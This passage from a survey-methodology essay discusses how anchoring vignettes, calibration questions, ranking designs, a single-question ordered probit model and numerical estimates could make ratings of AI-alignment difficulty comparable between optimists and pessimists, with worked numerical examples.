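A complete reversal seems less likely than a reduced gap. If pessimists carried 60% of their extra pessimism about alignment over to the vignettes, the shift would be 0.3. For the shift to reach 0.7, they would have to disagree with optimists more about the vignettes than about alignment. This is hard to imagine for vignettes about industrial machines, but it could happen with a vignette about a controversial technique, such as using interpretability tools to expose a hidden plan.

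A shift common to all the vignettes leaves no trace in the ratings. The answers depend only on how far the vignettes and alignment lie from a respondent's cut-points. Consider two possible worlds:

- Pessimists have an average belief of 0.5 and a cut-point of 1.0, and see every vignette as 0.3 harder than optimists do.
- Pessimists have an average belief of 0.2 and a cut-point of 0.7, and see the vignettes as optimists do.

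In both worlds, their average belief is 0.5 below their cut-point, and the vignette as they perceive it is 0.05 above it. Each answer therefore has the same probability in both worlds, and this remains true with more vignettes or answer categories if all the cut-points move together. A larger sample therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds. The order of the vignettes and the distances between them are also the same in both. As Bago d'Uva and colleagues explain, allowing groups to perceive even the reference vignette differently would make it impossible to estimate the model.

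### Stricter standards for alignment than for the vignettes

Violations of response consistency can push the result in the other direction. Suppose a researcher, Ines, believes that the difficulty of alignment is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and that Birch's is 6. For ordinary engineering problems, she says "very hard" only from 7 upwards. But she thinks people should take a problem that threatens humanity more seriously, so for alignment she says "very hard" from 4 upwards. So she rates alignment "very hard" and Birch "hard". The recode places alignment above Birch, although she believes alignment is easier.

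If many pessimists answered like Ines, the comparison between the groups would change too. Suppose pessimists' cut-point for "hard" is 1.0 for the vignettes but 0.6 for alignment, while optimists use 0.5 for both. If pessimists' average belief is 0.5, 46% of them call alignment "hard". The analyst applies the vignette cut-point of 1.0 to alignment and calculates their average belief as 0.9. The corrected gap is then 0.9, nearly twice the true gap.

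If optimists also lowered their cut-point for alignment by 0.4, the two errors would cancel and the corrected gap would be 0.5. But pessimists are more likely to think of human extinction when a question mentions AI. The illustrative questions are meant to limit this by defining success in terms of the same disaster for the AI system and for the machines, but a respondent could still think of a worse one.

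When both assumptions fail, the errors add up:

corrected gap = true gap − δ + κ.

Here δ is the extra difficulty that pessimists see in the vignettes, and κ is how much more they lower their cut-points for alignment than optimists do. If δ is 0.3 and κ is 0.4, the corrected gap is 0.6, close to the true gap of 0.5. An analyst could not tell that the accuracy of this result was partly luck.

### Defences

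The simplest way to guard against a shift in perception is to write vignettes about something other than AI, such as the industrial machines. This should make δ smaller than it would be with vignettes about AI systems, but will probably make κ larger.

A survey could therefore use two sets of vignettes, one about industrial machines and one about AI systems, and the analyst would calculate the corrected gap with each. If the results differed by more than sampling error, at least one set would violate an assumption. If the true gap were 0.5, AI vignettes with a δ of 0.3 and no other error would give 0.2, while machine vignettes with a κ of 0.4 and no other error would give 0.9. The true gap would lie between the two results, but the analyst could treat them as bounds only with good reason to think that the two sets err in opposite directions.

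Agreement between the sets would be weaker evidence, because both could give 0.2 if pessimists saw all engineering problems, with or without AI, as 0.3 harder. The sets should therefore differ in more than their wording, for example in whether they mention tests and hidden faults.

Comparing two sets of vignettes also requires many respondents. Suppose a survey of 1,274 people randomly gave half the respondents one set and half the other. Under the earlier assumptions about precision, it would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two corrected gaps only if that difference was about 0.44 or more. Giving everyone both sets would make the comparison more precise but double the number of vignettes each person had to rate.

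Since no test can rule out a common shift, the analyst should also report a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the shift. Suppose a survey finds a corrected gap of 0.4, with a standard error of 0.08. The table shows the true gap if the correction overstated or understated it by various amounts.

| Error in the corrected gap (κ − δ) | True gap | 95% interval |
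|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (understated) | 0.7 | 0.54 to 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 to 0.56 |
| 0.2 (overstated) | 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| 0.3 (overstated) | 0.1 | −0.06 to 0.26 |
| 0.5 (overstated) | −0.1 | −0.26 to 0.06 |

The survey would support the claim that pessimists believe alignment is harder as long as the correction overstated the gap by less than 0.24. Readers could then judge whether a larger error was plausible.

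The health surveys give a rough idea of how large an error is plausible. American men and women differed by 0.3 in the distance they saw between two pain vignettes, and people with different levels of education differed by up to 1.1. These figures describe distances rather than common shifts, and pain is a very different subject, but they suggest that an error of 0.3 would be unremarkable. In this example, an error of that size would leave the direction of the gap in doubt. A team should choose its range of plausible errors before seeing the results, as with the rules for dropping vignettes.

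Another option is to leave the ratings uncorrected. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues provisionally recommend this when the assumptions clearly fail. People who know the languages and cultures in a survey can often guess the direction of the bias in the original answers, but a faulty correction makes the bias much harder to guess. This argument is weaker for alignment, because nobody yet knows whether optimists or pessimists use the word "hard" more strictly. Publishing the raw gap beside the corrected one would at least let readers see how much the conclusion depends on the vignettes.

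## Other ways to make difficulty ratings comparable

A survey team that distrusts the vignette correction has alternatives to publishing the raw ratings. It could show respondents the vignettes first, to give them a common standard, or replace the answer scale with comparisons. It could also measure people's rating habits with unrelated questions, use the ratings alone to look for differences in how people use the scale, or ask for numbers instead of words.

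### Asking about the vignettes first

In 2004, King and colleagues advised researchers to ask about the target before showing the vignettes. *Anchoring Vignettes* explains that this order prevents the vignettes from influencing the answer about the target. Researchers might like respondents to learn all the vignettes first, but most people cannot remember them all.

King later recommended the opposite order, with the vignettes rated first. In *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, Hopkins and King (2010) ran randomised experiments in a national telephone survey and an online survey. They found that this order led respondents to define the answer scale in a common way. They did not consider this influence a bias, because it helped to communicate what the question meant.

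Both recommendations allow for the fact that vignettes can change the target rating. The change is helpful if it brings respondents' cut-points together, and harmful if it depends on which vignette came last or alters what people believe. In the earlier example, 31% of each group call alignment "hard" because the pessimists' higher cut-point hides a gap of 0.5 in average belief. If rating the vignettes first led everyone to adopt a cut-point of 0.75, 23% of optimists and 40% of pessimists would call alignment "hard", so the raw ratings would show the gap in belief.

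Other evidence on question order is mixed. Paccagnella and Guidolin (2023), in *Question Order and Panel Conditioning Analysing Self-Reported Data*, cite an experiment by Hoffmann on a small sample of German students, which did not confirm the benefit of asking about the vignettes first. The blog post *Optimal Design of Anchoring Vignettes* (2008) summarises a randomised experiment in which Jack Buckley found several patterns of bias from the order of the vignettes and the position of the target question. Buckley recommended randomisation or other methods to reduce them.

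Paccagnella and Guidolin studied customers of online banks in Italy, who rated how easy their bank's website was to navigate and also rated two vignettes. Question order affected both how satisfied the customers were and how they used the answer scale. These effects ran in opposite directions, so they could partly cancel out in the raw answers. In an alignment survey, reading about machines with hidden faults might likewise both teach respondents the scale and make them think alignment is harder.

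Such an effect might also differ between optimists and pessimists. Lau, Seltzer and Bianchi (2016) asked a sample of Americans about parents and adult children living together. Asking about a related vignette beforehand doubled the share of favourable answers among people whose attitudes were ambivalent or positive. The result shows that a described case can affect people differently depending on what they already think, although this was not an anchoring vignette.

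Asking about the vignettes first could also distort the vignette correction, because respondents would still be learning the scale when they rated the vignettes. In the example, suppose optimists and pessimists rate the vignettes with their original cut-points of 0.5 and 1.0, and adopt 0.75 only when they reach the target. The correction would then give a gap of 1.0, twice the true gap. Letting respondents revise their vignette ratings after reading the whole set might reduce this problem.

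An alignment survey could sensibly give each order to a random half of the respondents. The vignettes could not have influenced the half who rated alignment first, so the team could compare their ratings with those from surveys without vignettes. Comparing the two halves would show whether seeing the vignettes first changed the gap between optimists and pessimists.

### Describing the answers

A team could instead describe each answer option in detail. King and colleagues write that concrete labels are the earliest and still the most common way to anchor a scale, and that they help but are often not enough. V-Dem, for instance, describes its answer options but still uses vignettes.

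Difficulty is especially hard to describe because it has several parts. Suppose the answer "very hard" were described as "100,000 person-years of work, with up to three further attempts after a failure". A researcher who expected alignment to take 10,000 person-years, with no further attempts after a failure, would have no suitable answer. With vignettes, the researcher can weigh both facts and give each case an overall rating.

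The worlds in Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* would work better as survey answers than as vignettes. A respondent could choose the technique they expect to be sufficient, such as human feedback or interpretability tools. Researchers disagree about the order of the levels, but this matters less if the analyst treats the answers as separate predictions. The survey would then show which techniques optimists and pessimists expect to work, but not who believes alignment is harder overall.

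Another option is a *self-anchoring scale*, on which respondents define the endpoints. A researcher would name the easiest and hardest technical problems they could think of, then place alignment between them. King and colleagues say that this often makes answers less reliable and does not remove differences in scale use if respondents know different extreme examples. If one researcher named nuclear fusion as the hardest problem and another named P versus NP, they could rate alignment differently even if they agreed about its difficulty.

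### Comparing alignment with the vignettes directly

The recode uses two ratings to infer whether a respondent thinks alignment is harder than the problem in a vignette. Asking directly, "Is this problem harder or easier than Birch?", seems simpler. Respondents would not need an answer scale, so they could not differ in their cut-points.

In the example where 31% of each group call alignment "hard", asking respondents to compare alignment directly with the vignette would show the difference in beliefs. If the vignette's difficulty is 0.75 and respondents perceive it with the same error as before, 30% of optimists and 43% of pessimists would say alignment is harder.

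King and colleagues tried asking respondents which vignette was closest to their own level, but this worked less well than separate ratings, partly because people struggled to remember and assess all the vignettes at once. *Anchoring Vignettes* reports that comparing the target with one vignette at a time worked better but still did not fully correct for differences in scale use. Analysts who use direct comparisons also have to assume that the comparisons are free of these differences, whereas separate vignette ratings can reveal them.

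Hopkins and King also tested direct comparisons and found that combining the vignettes and the target in one comparison led to inconsistent and considerably less informative answers. Memory may be less of a problem for AI researchers who can reread the text on a screen. But one of Hopkins and King's two surveys was online, so a written format alone may not solve the problem.

Direct comparisons also depend on everyone seeing the same difficulty in a vignette. If pessimists saw the problem in the example as 0.5 harder than optimists did, 30% of both groups would say that alignment was harder, and the gap would disappear. A shift of that size has the same effect on the vignette correction. But direct comparisons avoid the error caused by respondents judging alignment by a stricter standard than they apply to the vignettes, as long as respondents compare the problems' difficulty and not how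 much concern each deserves.

The team could limit the number of comparisons by choosing each one based on the previous answer. With the five industrial machines from the illustrative survey, it would start with Rowan, the middle one. A respondent who thought alignment was harder would compare it with Birch next, and then with Cedar if necessary. Two or three answers would place alignment among the machines, but a careless first answer would put it in the wrong half. *Anchoring Vignettes* suggests a similar procedure for choosing which vignettes a respondent rates, but warns that it would need a new statistical method.

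### Ranking alignment among other AI problems

AI Impacts left each respondent to choose which "other problems in AI" to compare with alignment, whereas a ranking would specify them. The survey could list alignment and six other problems, such as building reliable household robots or explaining why neural networks generalise, and ask respondents to order them from easiest to hardest.

*Best-worst scaling* makes this task easier by showing respondents a few problems at a time and asking them to choose the hardest and the easiest. In a set of four, those two choices settle the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Seven problems can be arranged in seven sets of four so that each problem appears four times and each pair appears together twice. Each respondent then makes 14 choices.

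A simple score for each problem is the number of times a respondent chose it as the hardest minus the number of times they chose it as the easiest. In this design, the score runs from −4 to 4. The respondent never has to decide what counts as "hard", so a tendency to give or avoid extreme answers doesn't affect the scores.

The drawback is that the scores don't show how hard respondents think the problems are overall. Suppose Jonas believes that household robots, explaining generalisation and alignment have difficulties of 3, 4 and 5, while Kira believes they are 6, 7 and 8. Both give the same ranking, although Kira believes alignment is much harder. Each respondent's scores also add up to 0, so a group that thinks every problem is hard has the same average score as a group that thinks every problem is easy.

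Two people could also rank alignment differently because they disagree about the other problems. An optimist may rank alignment near the bottom because they think household robots are extremely hard. Best-worst scaling would improve AI Impacts' relative question, but it cannot replace a measure of how hard optimists and pessimists believe alignment is.

The team could add the five machines to the list as fixed points. But the machines were designed to have an obvious order, so many of the respondents' choices would reveal almost nothing. Asking respondents to compare alignment directly with two or three machines would be quicker.

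### Calibration questions

Some of the calibration questions used by Benjamin and colleagues leave very little room for dispute, such as how dark a circle is. A person's beliefs about AI should not affect how dark a circle looks, so if pessimists rated the same circles higher than optimists did, the likely reason would be that the two groups use rating scales differently.

The correction reverses the "shifter" and the "stretcher". Let y be someone's rating of alignment from 0 to 100, s their shifter and t their stretcher, and suppose the stretcher spreads ratings around 60. The rating on the average respondent's scale is

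x = 60 + (y − s − 60)/t.

Suppose all optimists rate alignment 70 and use the scale like the average respondent, with a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1. All pessimists rate it 85, with a shifter of 5 and a stretcher of 1.25. The pessimists' corrected rating is 60 + 20/1.25, or 76. The correction reduces the gap between the groups from 15 points to 6.

The correction works only if people use the rating scale for alignment the same way they use it for circles. If pessimists exaggerated the darkness of circles but used the scale for alignment just as optimists did, the 15-point gap would be real and the correction would wrongly remove 9 points of it. This is a serious concern because Benjamin and colleagues found only a weak link between how people use scales to rate shapes and how they use them to rate well-being.

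Questions about circles could also miss a real difference between raters. Optimists and pessimists might rate circles identically but require different levels of reliability before they call an engineering problem solved. Vignettes about machines are more likely to reveal this difference, although researchers may disagree about how hard the machines are to build.

Calibration questions about technical problems would be a compromise. Computer scientists would probably agree on how hard it is to write a program that sorts a list of names. But the problems they agree on will mostly be easy, and the important differences are likely to be in how they use "hard" and "very hard". In an alignment survey, calibration questions seem most useful for checking whether either group gives high or extreme ratings in general.

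### A model for a single question

All of these methods need extra questions or a different target question. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, proposes a way to look for differences in how groups use the scale, with only one rating from each person and a record of their group. This would be attractive for the 2023 AI Impacts data, which contain no vignettes.

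The model gives each group g an average, μ_g, and a "discrimination", λ_g, which is higher when the group's answers are less spread out. The probability of answer k is

Pr(y = k) = Φ(λ_g(μ_g − τ_k)) − Φ(λ_g(μ_g − τ_(k+1))),

where τ_k and τ_(k+1) are the lower and upper limits of that answer. These limits are the same for every group, so the model has to express any difference in cut-points as a difference in averages or discriminations. The analyst fixes the overall level by making the group averages add up to 0, and adds a penalty that pulls the groups together. Padgett uses an "alignment" penalty, which has nothing to do with AI alignment. Padgett advises analysts to try many strengths of penalty, because the estimates can depend on it.

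A group is flagged for possible differential scale use if its average is more than 0.255 from 0, or if its discrimination is below 0.90 or above 1.10. A difference of 0.255 would change a probability of 50% by about 10 percentage points. Padgett also recommends checking whether the difference is statistically significant.

Padgett illustrates the model with a question about happiness. Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Turkey were outside the limits for a wide range of penalties, while Kenya and Egypt were outside them only when the penalty was fairly small. But Padgett acknowledges that Indonesians may really be happier, or may tend to give higher answers to such questions, and that these explanations can't be separated with one question. A difference in discrimination also has two possible explanations. People in India may differ more in how they answer questions about happiness, or the question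 may be worse at distinguishing happy from unhappy people there.

To treat an unusual average as evidence of differential scale use, the analyst has to assume that the groups' beliefs are nearly equal on average, which is what a comparison of optimists and pessimists is meant to test. The table applies the limit of 0.255 to the four cases from the earlier example, in which the optimists' cut-point is 0.5 and the pessimists believe alignment is 0.5 harder. Any difference in cut-points is assumed to be the same for every answer, and the penalty is left out.

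| Pessimists' cut-point | Do the cut-points differ? | Averages in the model (optimists, pessimists) | Outside the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | −0.25, 0.25 | No |
| 1.0 | Yes | 0, 0 | No |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.25, −0.25 | No |
| 0 | Yes | −0.5, 0.5 | Yes |

The analyst would miss the difference in cut-points whether it hid or reversed the gap in beliefs. If the groups had identical cut-points and a true gap of 0.8, both would fall outside the limit, and the analyst would mistake a real disagreement for a difference in scale use. A penalty would pull the averages closer together, but it could not show how much of a difference came from beliefs.

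Padgett presents the model as a working proposal and says it should not replace multi-question methods when those are available. The model could still help a team with ratings from many countries or subfields decide which groups to study more closely with vignettes.

### Asking for probabilities or quantities

Someone might object that the whole problem comes from words like "hard", and that the survey should ask for numbers instead. Even *Anchoring Vignettes* favors direct measurement whenever possible. A survey could ask for the chance that an AI system built with today's methods will cause the disaster described in the illustrative target question. It could also ask how many person-years of work would reduce that chance below 1 in 1,000.

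This objection is strong because probabilities and quantities have units, so respondents don't have to decide where "hard" begins. Two researchers who both answer "very hard" might give chances of 2% and 40%, a difference the shared rating would hide. Separate questions about risk and work could also show that optimists and pessimists agree about one and disagree about the other. If developers build such a system, people may be able to check some of the forecasts against what happened, which they can't do with a rating of "hard".

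But respondents can still interpret a question differently when it asks for a number, as readers' comments on CaML's percentage questions suggest. In a question about person-years, one researcher might count only work on alignment, while another also counts the security needed to keep the system contained. A researcher who expects AI systems to do most of the work might count only the human hours. *Anchoring Vignettes* warns that respondents regularly find unintended interpretations of questions that seem unambiguous to the researchers who wrote them.

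A precise question may also leave out part of what the team wanted to know. King and colleagues note that very concrete questions about broad concepts often give more reliable measurements but not more valid ones. For example, someone may think alignment will take little work but require an idea that nobody knows how to find. An estimate of person-years would miss much of why they consider it hard.

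People also differ in how they report numbers. Benjamin and colleagues measured shifters and stretchers in ratings from 0 to 100. Those ratings were not probabilities, but estimates with real units are also sensitive to the format of the question, as AI Impacts' forecasts and the risk estimates collected by Karger and co-authors showed.

Small probabilities are particularly vulnerable to rounding. A respondent who uses only whole percentages must answer either 0% or 1% when they mean 0.3%, and the limit of 1 in 1,000 lies between those answers. If optimists tended to round down and pessimists to round up, the survey would exaggerate their disagreement. The survey could offer answers such as "1 in 300" and "1 in 1,000", but the range of options might then influence the estimates. When respondents estimate person-years, a few answers in the tens of millions can dominate a group's average, so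 the analyst should compare medians or logarithms.

These differences are hard to correct with calibration questions. Asking how many person-years the Apollo programme took, for example, would measure what respondents know about its history as well as how they use large numbers.

Even so, numerical questions seem better than difficulty ratings when the team can define the event or quantity it cares about. Vignettes are more clearly useful when the team wants an overall judgement that includes factors with no common unit, such as the need for new ideas. A survey could ask for both, with a random half of respondents giving the numbers first in case doing so influences their ratings.

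### Choosing a method

The table assumes that the alignment survey has the five illustrative vignettes.

| Method | Extra work for each respondent | Key assumption | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes after the target | Five ratings | Respondents see the same difficulty in each vignette and rate alignment by the same standard | How far apart are the groups' overall judgements of difficulty? |
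| Vignettes before the target | Five ratings | The vignettes bring cut-points together without changing beliefs | How do ratings compare after everyone has seen the same examples? |
| Described answers | Longer answers to read | Each answer combines facts that respondents also expect to go together | Which of several described situations do respondents expect? |
| Direct comparison with vignettes | Two to five comparisons | Respondents see the same difficulty in each vignette and can compare it reliably with alignment | Do more pessimists than optimists think alignment is harder than a given case? |
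| Best-worst scaling | 14 choices among seven problems | Respondents understand the listed problems in the same way | Where does alignment rank among problems in AI? |
| Calibration questions | Up to 18 ratings | Rating habits carry over to alignment | Does either group tend to give high or extreme ratings? |
| Single-question model | None | The groups' average beliefs are nearly equal | Which of many groups have unusual ratings that need a closer look? |
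| Numerical questions | One or two estimates, with longer definitions | Respondents share the definitions and report numbers in similar ways | How likely is a defined failure, or how much work would prevent it? |
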